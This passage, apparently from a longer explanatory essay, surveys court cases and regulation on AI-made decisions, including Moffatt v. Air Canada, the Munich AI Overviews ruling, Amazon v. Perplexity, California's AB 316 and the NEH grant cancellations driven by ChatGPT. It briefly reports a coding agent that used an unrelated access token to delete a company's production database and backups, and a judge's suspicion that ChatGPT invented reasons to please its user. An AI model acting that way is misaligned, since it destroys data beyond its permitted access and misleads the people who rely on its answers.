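# Court cases on AI decisions made without human supervision

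## Delegated decisions and the stages of a lawsuit

Companies and public bodies use software to sort job applications, flag insurance claims for refusal, buy goods and choose which grants to end. In some organisations a person weighs the output before deciding, while in others it takes effect with no check, or one too brief to change anything. People who lost work, money or medical cover this way have sued, and judges have had to apply rules mostly designed for human decision-makers. Many of the best-known rulings only let a claim go forward. Understanding them requires knowing what it means for software to decide something and how much a court settles when it rules early in a case.

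### From support to decision

Decision support is software output that a person weighs with other information before deciding. An automated decision is one that software produces and that takes effect without human review, or with only nominal review. The same program can be used for both. A credit score is decision support if a loan officer also reads the application, but the decision is automated if everyone below a cut-off gets a refusal letter. Labeling a tool "advisory" in a written policy therefore does little to show how it is used.

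In *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026), Colorado trial lawyer Rick Wagner describes how software meant to advise employees can end up making the decision. He imagines a health insurer whose software flags claims for extra scrutiny. Official policy tells the adjusters, the employees who assess claims, to review each flagged claim independently. But they have heavy caseloads, and their managers measure them on speed. An adjuster who wants to ignore a flag has to write up the reasons, while following it takes no extra work. People who have seen a machine be right many times also look less closely, which psychologists call automation bias. The flag ends up deciding the claim, even though the official policy hasn't changed.

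Simple rule-based software can raise the same issues as modern AI. From the late 1990s, many American insurers used Colossus, a program that applied fixed rules to injury claims and recommended a settlement figure. Insurers maintained that adjusters could depart from the figure. According to Wagner, litigation and regulatory investigations revealed that the figure often served as an anchor even when a person nominally reviewed the claim.

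On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published findings on recruitment from its work with more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations*. Most of the employers believed they were using decision support, but the regulator concluded in *Meaningful human involvement* that in practice they were making solely automated decisions. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The rejected candidates have therefore had an automated decision, even though a successful candidate for the same job may have had a human one. The ICO does not say how many employers had each failing, so its findings are better evidence that decision support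 can turn into automated decision-making than of how often it does.

Regulators have tried to define real human review. The ICO says the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Human work on the tool's design does not count, because it happens long before anyone applies. The California Privacy Protection Agency has a three-part test, which Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* sets out. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules are narrower than the first draft. The agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*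 that it dropped technology that merely "substantially facilitates" a human decision and removed insurance from the list of covered decisions.

Neither test fixes a minimum time per case. That leaves courts to work out what a short review is worth.

### Four hundred files a day

A hypothetical insurer uses a model to recommend whether to pay or refuse each claim. One employee must approve every recommended refusal before the insurer sends the refusal letter. She approves 400 in an eight-hour day, an average of 72 seconds each if she takes no breaks.

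An average of 72 seconds per file does not establish that the model made the decisions. That is enough time for a duplicate claim but far too little for a disputed operation with a long medical history. The reviewer may also divide her time unevenly. If she spends 20 seconds on each of 380 files, she has more than 17 minutes for each of the other 20. In that case, those 20 claimants got a review and the other 380 probably did not, so a court needs the log for the file of the person who is suing.

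It would also need to know what she sees. If her screen shows only the recommendation and a button, more time would not help her. If it shows the medical records, the policy terms and the model's reasons, 72 seconds might be enough for an easy case. Her training also matters, as does whether she can simply order payment when she disagrees or must fill in a form, ask a supervisor and miss her target.

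The figure of 400 approvals leaves out the files she sends back. If she handles 450 files and overturns the model on 50, her time per file falls to 64 seconds, but the evidence that she is exercising judgment becomes much stronger. A record of no reversals is harder to interpret, because an excellent model and an inattentive reviewer would both produce it. Someone would have to re-examine a sample of the refusals to tell the two apart.

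These numbers are plausible. In a suit against the American health insurer Cigna, the plaintiffs allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The invented employee has sixty times as long. The plaintiffs took the figure from the news organisation ProPublica, and Cigna disputes this account. According to Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, a spokesperson called the system "a simple tool to accelerate physician payments" and said the press had misrepresented it.

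Even a complete record would not answer "who decided?" in the abstract, because lawyers break that question into narrower ones:

- Whose act was the refusal? This is attribution, the legal step of treating an act as that of a particular person or organisation.
- Did a person really review it?
- Was the insurer free to hand the decision over at all? A statute may reserve a decision to a named official, and an insurance policy may promise a doctor's judgment.
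- Who was at fault, if nobody chose to refuse this particular claim wrongly?
- How can the claimant prove any of this, when the insurer holds the logs?

These questions can have different answers. Wagner argues that an organisation which selects a system, sets its parameters and builds it into daily work acts through that system, so its outputs are part of the organisation's own conduct. If he is right, the refusal is the insurer's act whether the employee spent 72 seconds on it or none. The time she spent would still matter a great deal under a data protection law that depends on whether a human was involved, or under a policy that promised a doctor's review.

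### Three meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" has several meanings, which often causes confusion in disputes about whose act an AI decision was. In computer science, an agent is software that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. In current usage, an AI agent carries out tasks in several steps on its own, such as booking a holiday rather than just suggesting an itinerary. The term describes what the software can do, not its legal status.

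A legal agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Both must agree to this arrangement under the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the usual American reference, which is a summary of judge-made law by a body of legal experts. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the examples of an estate agent who negotiates a house purchase and a bar manager who orders stock. Such agents can bind their principals to contracts, sometimes even without permission, if the other side reasonably believed they had it.

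Software fits poorly into agency law because both principal and agent must be persons, as Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, add that software cannot consent to anything, and that the law keeps human agents in line largely through threats, such as losing their pay or becoming personally liable for a deal they had no authority to make, but a program has no pay to lose. Some scholars nevertheless want society to take the word "agent" in its legal sense and treat such software like human agents. Desai and Riedl prefer to use agency law as a list of harms to prevent through engineering. A company that supplies software, however, can be an agent because it is a legal person, and some plaintiffs have built claims against suppliers on that basis.

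A statute or regulation can also define "agent" for its own purposes. California's privacy rules let consumers send requests through an "authorized agent", which the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) defines as a natural person or a business entity. An AI agent is neither, although the company running one could qualify.

Courts sometimes have to decide whether a statute's terms cover software. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant in its Comet browser that shopped in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts at the customers' direction. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law aimed at "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and on a similar California law. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the assistant is "a tool,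 not a person for statutory purposes" and that, on the facts before it, the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges limited this holding to "access" under the anti-hacking laws. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (claims for wrongful harm).

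### What a ruling proves

Suppose a policyholder whose claim the invented insurer refused sues in the United States, alleging that nobody read his file. The insurer will probably file a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. A ruling that lets the case proceed means that a 72-second review may be unlawful under the law in question, provided it happened as alleged. The Cigna plaintiffs won this kind of ruling on 31 March 2025, when a federal district court in California allowed their class action to proceed, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). The court did not find that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request. A dismissal can be more informative about the law, since it may mean that the claim fails even if every alleged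 fact is true.

A plaintiff who cannot wait for trial may ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that keeps the situation unchanged. The judge must predict whether the plaintiff is likely to win and whether he will suffer irreparable harm without the order, and must also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), Virginia drivers had won such an order against a law that suspended their licences, and the state then repealed the law before trial. The justices held that the drivers could not recover their lawyers' fees as the "prevailing party", because no court had conclusively decided their claim. They cited *Sole v. Wyner*, in which a plaintiff won a preliminary injunction after an abbreviated hearing and then lost on the merits.

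Two courts have made opposite predictions about Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. The district court granted Amazon an injunction on 9 March 2026 because it thought Amazon was likely to succeed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed and vacated (cancelled) the injunction. Perplexity has not won the lawsuit, which the Ninth Circuit sent back to the district court.

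If the policyholder's claim survives, discovery begins, and each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. An order to produce the review logs means that the judge considers them relevant to a claim still before the court, but it is not evidence of what they contain. It may still be the most important ruling for the policyholder, because without the logs he has little evidence beyond his refusal letter.

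Once the evidence is in, either side can ask for summary judgment, a judgment without trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. If the logs show that the employee never opened the file, and the insurer cannot contradict them, a judge may be able to decide the point at this stage. Because this ruling rests on evidence, it deserves far more weight than a refusal to dismiss. A denial of summary judgment usually means that the evidence conflicts, as when the log records nine seconds but the employee testifies that she had read a summary on the previous screen.

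A trial then settles whom to believe. A jury's verdict, normally given without reasons, covers only one insurer's practice on the evidence presented, so another jury could find differently about another insurer. On appeal, the judges mostly accept the facts found at trial and check whether the trial court applied the law correctly. They may affirm the result, reverse it, or vacate it and order the lower court to reconsider.

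Most cases settle before a court decides them. An insurer may settle because its logs would hurt its defense or because a trial would cost more than the claim, and an outsider cannot tell which. Similarly, state regulators' multistate settlement with the insurer Allstate over its use of Colossus is good evidence that the regulators were concerned, but it does little to show what a court would have found. Some settlements become consent decrees, which a judge approves and can enforce, but the U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Lackey* that even these reflect the parties' own resolution of the dispute.

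### Which courts a ruling binds

How far a ruling applies beyond its own parties depends on which court made it. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, 2025) describes the American federal system, in which 94 district courts hold trials, 12 regional courts of appeals sit above them, and the Supreme Court is at the top. A court must follow only the higher courts that cover its territory. A district court's decision binds no other court, and a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) confirms that it does not bind even the same judge in a different case. Every other judge is therefore free to accept or reject the ruling that let the Cigna case proceed, based on the quality of its reasoning.

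The Ninth Circuit's opinion in the Amazon case carries more weight. Federal district courts in California and the other western states must follow its reading of "access", within the limits the judges set, but courts in New York or Texas need not. The Ninth Circuit does not treat its unpublished decisions as precedent, so those carry less weight even within the circuit.

Each state's highest court has final authority over that state's law, including most of the law on contracts and negligence. Lower federal courts and the courts of other states cannot bind a state's courts. Wagner, for example, argues that software outputs are the organisation's own conduct. He is writing about Colorado, but the two Colossus cases he cites come from New Mexico's highest court and a federal district court in Pennsylvania. A Colorado judge may find them persuasive but is free to disagree.

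A ruling from Canada, Australia or Singapore, which also build law from precedent, can likewise only persuade a judge in another country. In the European Union, much of the law governing disputes about automated decisions is EU law, and courts in every member state must follow the EU Court of Justice's interpretation of it. Wayne's description of continental Europe's civil-law systems, in which courts take each case anew without regard to how earlier courts handled similar issues, is therefore too simple for these disputes.

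## Can an organisation disown what its AI system did?

An organisation that does not want to answer for its software can try a short argument:

1. The system acted by itself.
2. What a system does by itself is not the organisation's act.
3. So the organisation is not liable.

The first premise is factual and often partly true. Nobody at an airline decides what its chatbot will write to the next passenger. The second premise is legal, and most of the argument rests on it. Even if both were true, the conclusion would not follow, because organisations can also be responsible for the acts of others. An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even though employees act much more independently than software does.

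Defendants usually make this argument less plainly. Some say that the words came from somebody else, or that the customer gave the order. The US government has tried to blame ChatGPT in litigation over cancelled humanities grants.

### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved travellers, and Moffatt asked its chatbot about them. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price return tickets, applied for the reduced rate on 17 November and spent months asking for a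 partial refund. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

Moffatt then brought a small claim in British Columbia. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". *AI and Liability* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes the "separate legal entity" phrase as the airline's own, but it is Rivers's paraphrase. The airline's actual argument was broader, because it would also have freed Air Canada from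 liability for information from its call-centre staff.

Rivers rejected the second premise. He held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He could not examine the first premise because Air Canada did not tell him how the chatbot worked, and it may have been a simple script.

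Once Rivers had decided that the words were the airline's, Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation to hold it liable. This requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers found all five. Air Canada objected that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but it did not explain why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It also relied on its contract terms without producing them. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

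The *Moffatt* decision is weak support for a general rule. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, with no lawyer for Moffatt and an employee representing the airline. He found carelessness without any evidence of how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot. Five days later, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) told colleagues in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that the decision was low-level and analysed the problem rather superficially. A defendant with good test records might have won on carelessness, but it is harder to see what evidence would have shown that the chatbot's words were not the defendant's own.

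### Google's AI Overviews

In Munich, Google made the subtler argument that the content belonged to the websites its AI had summarised. It did not claim that the AI was independent.

In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, a generated summary that appears with the search results. Google's own autocomplete offered this combination of search terms. The summary began with "yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps, billing them after phone calls that never took place, and changing its name to avoid identification. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business. The publisher complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and the publisher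 complained again through an online form. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

On 28 May 2026, the regional court, LG München I (2026), granted most of the interim injunction that the publisher and one of its subsidiaries had requested. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. German law distinguishes people who cause a harm directly from those who only contribute to it. Search engines normally count as contributors when they list other people's pages, so they have to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. Google wanted the same treatment for its overviews.

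The judges refused, because the overview was Google's own statement. It had its own wording and structure, gave advice on what to do about the alleged scam and, most importantly, made accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it had to accept the results as its own. The first premise therefore weakened Google's case, because Google could not attribute to anyone else what its software had added by itself.

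Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI output blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a person who makes a false statement is not normally excused just because others could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, since many people read only the headline. The overview made sense on its own and carried no warning that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check. If everyone had to open every link, the feature would also lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. A prominent warning might help a defendant in a later case, but the point about usefulness would still be an obstacle.

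Another reason was that the publisher could not sue the websites, because they had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to stop a harmful false statement that took some investigation to disprove.

Automation weakened Google's case in two further ways. When the judges weighed free speech against the publisher's reputation, they gave Google's side less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. The court also saw a continuing risk, although Google pointed out that the overview had since changed, because Google had given no binding promise and could not rule out that its algorithms would repeat the accusations.

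The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. This kind of injunction requires no fault, and the court awarded no damages. The court also did not decide whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained. Google maintains that its overviews "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal (Xpert.Digital, 2026).

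A great deal depends on that appeal. Schneier estimates that 16,000 wrong summaries appear every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the real number must be lower, and most errors harm nobody. Even so, no staff could check every summary.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Munich judges considered Google's control over its algorithms important. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the American appeals court put more weight on who had given the order.

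Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* quotes the court's description of Perplexity's assistant, which works in a loop. When a user of the Comet browser asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser view and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The judges concluded that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", since it relies on the user's direction and the servers' instructions, so they rejected the first premise. That left either the customer, who chose the task, or Perplexity, whose servers worked out the steps, as the person who had accessed Amazon's computers.

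In March the district court ruled for Amazon, a decision McCarthy called "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the anti-hacking law to AI agents. In August the Ninth Circuit reasoned that the assistant was only a tool, so it was customers who accessed Amazon, through their own computers. The court distinguished the case on this basis from *Power Ventures*, an earlier decision involving Facebook.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The anti-hacking law carries criminal penalties, and the court worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an AI agent.

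The court's reasoning is weakest on the similar California law. That law is broader than the federal one because it also covers a person who causes the access, which could plausibly include a company whose servers direct each step on the site. The court nevertheless reached the same result for largely the same reasons.

Perplexity has therefore managed to disown the access for now, because the court attributed it to another person. The court did not find that the software was responsible for itself. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote, and tort claims over the assistant's actions remain an open question.

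Customers could also face contract claims if they send an assistant where Amazon's terms of service forbid it, because a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through those terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, comments on McCarthy's post that the decision invites courts to examine what a supplier does to help its users. At some point the supplier will have done enough to become the legally relevant actor, but nobody yet knows how much help that takes.

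### What California took away

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. These defendants may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The wording covers suppliers, deployers and individual users.

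AB 316 creates no new liability. Defendants cannot use the fact that an AI system acted by itself as a defence, but the plaintiff still has to prove a claim, often under California's general rule that people answer for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis sets out that rule as existing law, and notes that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain. Defendants may still use any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to a summary in the legal database AGORA, they may also present evidence that other people or companies share the fault.

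Suppose a landlord's chatbot, meant for repair requests, tells a tenant to mix two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas. The landlord cannot defend himself by saying that the chatbot acted on its own. He can argue that something else made the tenant ill, that the supplier had changed the model without telling him, or that no reasonable landlord would have expected a repair chatbot to give advice about chemicals. The last defence is close to the forbidden one, but it concerns the landlord's own care, meaning what he knew, tested and could have prevented. Judges will have to distinguish the two even when skilled lawyers try to blur them.

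The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. It would have ruled out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. But it probably would not have stopped Perplexity from arguing that the customer was the one who accessed Amazon, because that argument puts the responsibility on another person.

### The FTC chairman's view

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, attacked the first premise at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes him as saying that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody would ask, "what do we do about the tool?" Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson also said that when companies had described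 systems escaping human control, audit trails later showed that the systems had followed someone's instructions.

That is not true of every incident. Brinsa describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's production database and backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, which is about as strong a case for the first premise as a defendant could hope for. But people had made it possible for the token to authorise the deletion and for the cloud platform to carry it out without requiring confirmation. It is more useful to ask whether those people were negligent.

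Ferguson's remarks do not bind courts, but they suggest how the agency may use its existing powers. Five days later, a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI companies, as BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports. Ferguson would still limit suppliers' responsibility for what their products do. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. In his view, a supplier whose product has lawful uses should answer for a customer's deception only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the customer intended. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

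Treating software as a tool can also leave gaps in the law. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. The federal statute applies only if a person intentionally accesses a computer. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody asked it to enter, a court may easily trace the act to a company but find that no one there had the necessary intent.

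### The wrong mattress

These rulings leave much undecided, as a hypothetical purchase shows. A bank offers its customers an AI shopping assistant that a software company developed. A customer asks it to buy a 60 by 120 cm cot mattress for less than $100. The assistant orders a 70 by 140 cm mattress, cut to order, for $95. The seller refuses to take it back.

The customer's first dispute is with the seller, who wants to keep the money. None of the decisions above settles whether the customer is bound by the purchase. The Ninth Circuit treated the customer as the person using the site, but only for the purposes of anti-hacking law. Ordinary contract principles probably favour the seller, who received a normal order from the customer's account and had no reason to doubt it. Schneier wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. That does not help much here, because both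 the bank and the customer could be said to have deployed the assistant. He asks whether Visa, which is building shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for purchases that its customers don't want.

If she has to pay the seller, whether she can recover the money from someone else depends on what went wrong. If she typed the wrong size, she bears the loss. If she typed the right size but the bank had configured the assistant to substitute the nearest size in stock without asking, the bank looks responsible. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) would hold the deployer responsible for the choice of tasks, the access it grants and the approval steps, and the developer responsible for defects in the design. If the assistant also told her that the mattress would fit her cot, she can cite *Moffatt* to argue that the bank itself made a careless false statement.

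If the developer's software misread the dimensions, she may still find it hard to recover her loss from the developer. She probably has no contract with it, and courts are often reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses in negligence claims. Europe's revised Product Liability Directive makes software developers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Hennis explains that it covers injury, property damage and the loss of data not used for work, when caused by products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It therefore does not cover the purchase of a mattress in the wrong size. She may do better to claim from the bank, which can then try to recover the money from the developer under their contract.

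In California, the bank could not avoid liability by arguing that the assistant chose the mattress autonomously. It would have a stronger defence if it could show that she had approved the order on a screen that clearly displayed "70 × 140". Rivers and the Munich judges were not persuaded by the argument that people could have checked, but in those cases the information was on other pages. Here the correct information would have been in front of her when she pressed the button, and AB 316 lets a defendant present evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

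The bank's terms of use may matter even more, because they might say that customers accept all purchases the assistant makes. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so *Moffatt* does not show whether such a clause would work.

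## Human review in an American court: the cancelled humanities grants

The US government tried to blame ChatGPT in a case about cancelled humanities grants. In early April 2025 it cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to writers, researchers and institutions. Three scholarly associations, led by the American Council of Learned Societies, sued in New York. The Authors Guild and seven grant holders also sued, and the court joined the two cases. On 7 May 2026 the federal district judge Colleen McMahon, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds: free speech, equal protection and the lack of any legal power to cancel the grants.

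The judge granted summary judgment based on the emails, the spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the people who drew up the lists. Her opinion therefore shows in unusual detail how officials acted on AI output without checking it.

### From a spreadsheet to a cancellation letter

The NEH normally awards grants slowly. Outside experts review each proposal, followed by staff and then a council made up mostly of private citizens, before the agency's chair makes the final decision. The agency rarely terminates a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, and the examples he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

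In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, funding connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff rated the connection of each award made since January 2021 to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable, but their review did not cancel any awards.

On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh came to meet the agency's leaders. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body inside the President's executive office. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or with grants before that year. Without using AI, Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

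He used ChatGPT on the grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". He used the same prompt for each grant, submitting the short description from the spreadsheet and asking, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters", starting with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation.

This prompt made a "Yes" likely. The words "at all" cover the faintest connection, and 120 characters leave room for about twenty words of reasoning. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure what ChatGPT took it to mean. Some of the results were absurd:

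- A history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building and waste codes came back as "Yes". The explanation described the industry's influence on officials and ended with "#DEI".
- An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome counted as DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law".
- So did the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, for celebrating Dutch colonial culture. The Dutch settlers, McMahon remarked, were "most assuredly not a historically marginalized group".

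She suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated question that the user wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. She pointed to the known tendency of such tools to make things up, and to the "utter lack of reasoning" behind many of the explanations. The breadth of the question may be enough to explain ChatGPT's answers. It did sometimes answer "No", for example for a project in which veterans in West Texas would discuss war literature.

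Fox copied the explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined these results with the staff ratings to make the final lists of about 1,477 grants to cancel. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed in the signature of the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, and sent them from an email address outside the agency. One version, which did not mention ChatGPT, told grantees that the NEH was redirecting its funds to further the President's agenda.

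### Twenty-seven documents

The plaintiffs learned about ChatGPT only because they sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents, which it presented as the complete record of the decision. None showed who had chosen which grants to cancel, by what criteria or with what software. With little more evidence than this, the judge granted a preliminary injunction in July 2025 because she thought the plaintiffs would probably win their free speech claim. She was not yet persuaded that DOGE had acted without legal authority.

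In December 2025 the court held that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to produce the rest. On 13 February 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, McMahon wrote on one of the plaintiffs' motions that she was "quite tired of your discovery disputes" and wanted the documents by Monday, even if that was a federal holiday. The government eventually handed over about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence of the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. In her judgment, McMahon found that the government had not searched for the documents in good faith and that the court had received misrepresentations about whether the record was complete.

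The new evidence changed the result on one ground, DOGE's lack of power. In July 2025 the plaintiffs had failed to show that they would probably win on that ground, but ten months later they won on it without a trial. The first 27 documents had shown neither the software nor the people using it.

McDonald had set his messages on the app Signal to delete themselves after "a matter of days", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and Fox and Cavanaugh had also used the app. The scholarly associations asked the judge to presume that the lost messages would have hurt the government's case. She refused because the associations had proved their case without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of court. Plaintiffs with fewer surviving emails could more easily show that losing messages had harmed their case, but they would still have to prove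 intent to get the presumption, which is hard when the app deletes messages automatically.

### Three people who could have checked

Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald all had the lists before the letters went out, so the government could at least claim that people had been involved.

Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at the description of each project, the size of the grant and whether any money was left to pay. Asked whether they had read the applications, he answered, "We did not." They had not looked at project websites either. He thought the spreadsheet descriptions were thorough enough.

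Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which would make them decision support. But the judge found no evidence that Fox had seriously considered whether any of them made sense. Neither he nor the government's lawyers could identify an occasion when he read a rationale, disagreed with it and spared the grant. Cavanaugh also agreed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, so no decision remained once Fox had copied across a "Yes" from ChatGPT.

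McDonald knew the agency's work and formally had the authority. But nobody had told him that the rationales came from ChatGPT, and he testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. When the plaintiffs' lawyers showed him examples, he conceded that several did not identify anything he would call DEI. One concerned a plan to digitise old medical books with paper flaps, which ChatGPT had flagged for "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". On 1 April 2025 he had asked Fox to keep funding projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but acknowledged in the same email that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" the recommendation.

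McDonald nevertheless claimed in his deposition that he had been "the final decider". Such a conflict would often have to go to trial, but the judge decided it herself because his own email and much of his other testimony contradicted the claim. He could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. She called his name on the letters "a fig leaf".

### ChatGPT as the government's instrument

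McMahon understood the government to be arguing that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. In the passage she quotes from its brief, the government makes a milder claim, that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of each grant and "inform DEI rationale". This is closer to describing ChatGPT as an aid to decisions.

She rejected both versions. The first reminded her of a comedy character who blamed the devil for her behaviour. It also reminded her of the lawyers whom courts have punished for filing briefs with citations that AI had invented, who could have blamed ChatGPT too. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and it then used the answers to justify cancelling grant after grant. She concluded that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that its classifications were the government's own.

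Probably little of this depends on the missing review. If Fox had spent an hour on each answer and agreed with all of them, the classifications would have been even more plainly his. The lack of review mattered more narrowly, because the government could not argue that a person had looked again and cancelled the grants on some other, lawful ground.

This reasoning fits the Air Canada and Munich decisions, which also held organisations responsible for what their software produced. But the judge said only that the classifications were the government's "for constitutional purposes". Someone suing a private company can use her reasoning, but will need to apply it to a rule outside the Constitution.

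### Would careful review have saved the cancellations?

The judgment does not create a legal duty for a person to check AI output before acting on it, though a company that checks will make fewer mistakes. We can test this by imagining a more careful Fox, who writes down a definition of DEI, reads every application, corrects each of ChatGPT's errors and spends six months on the work.

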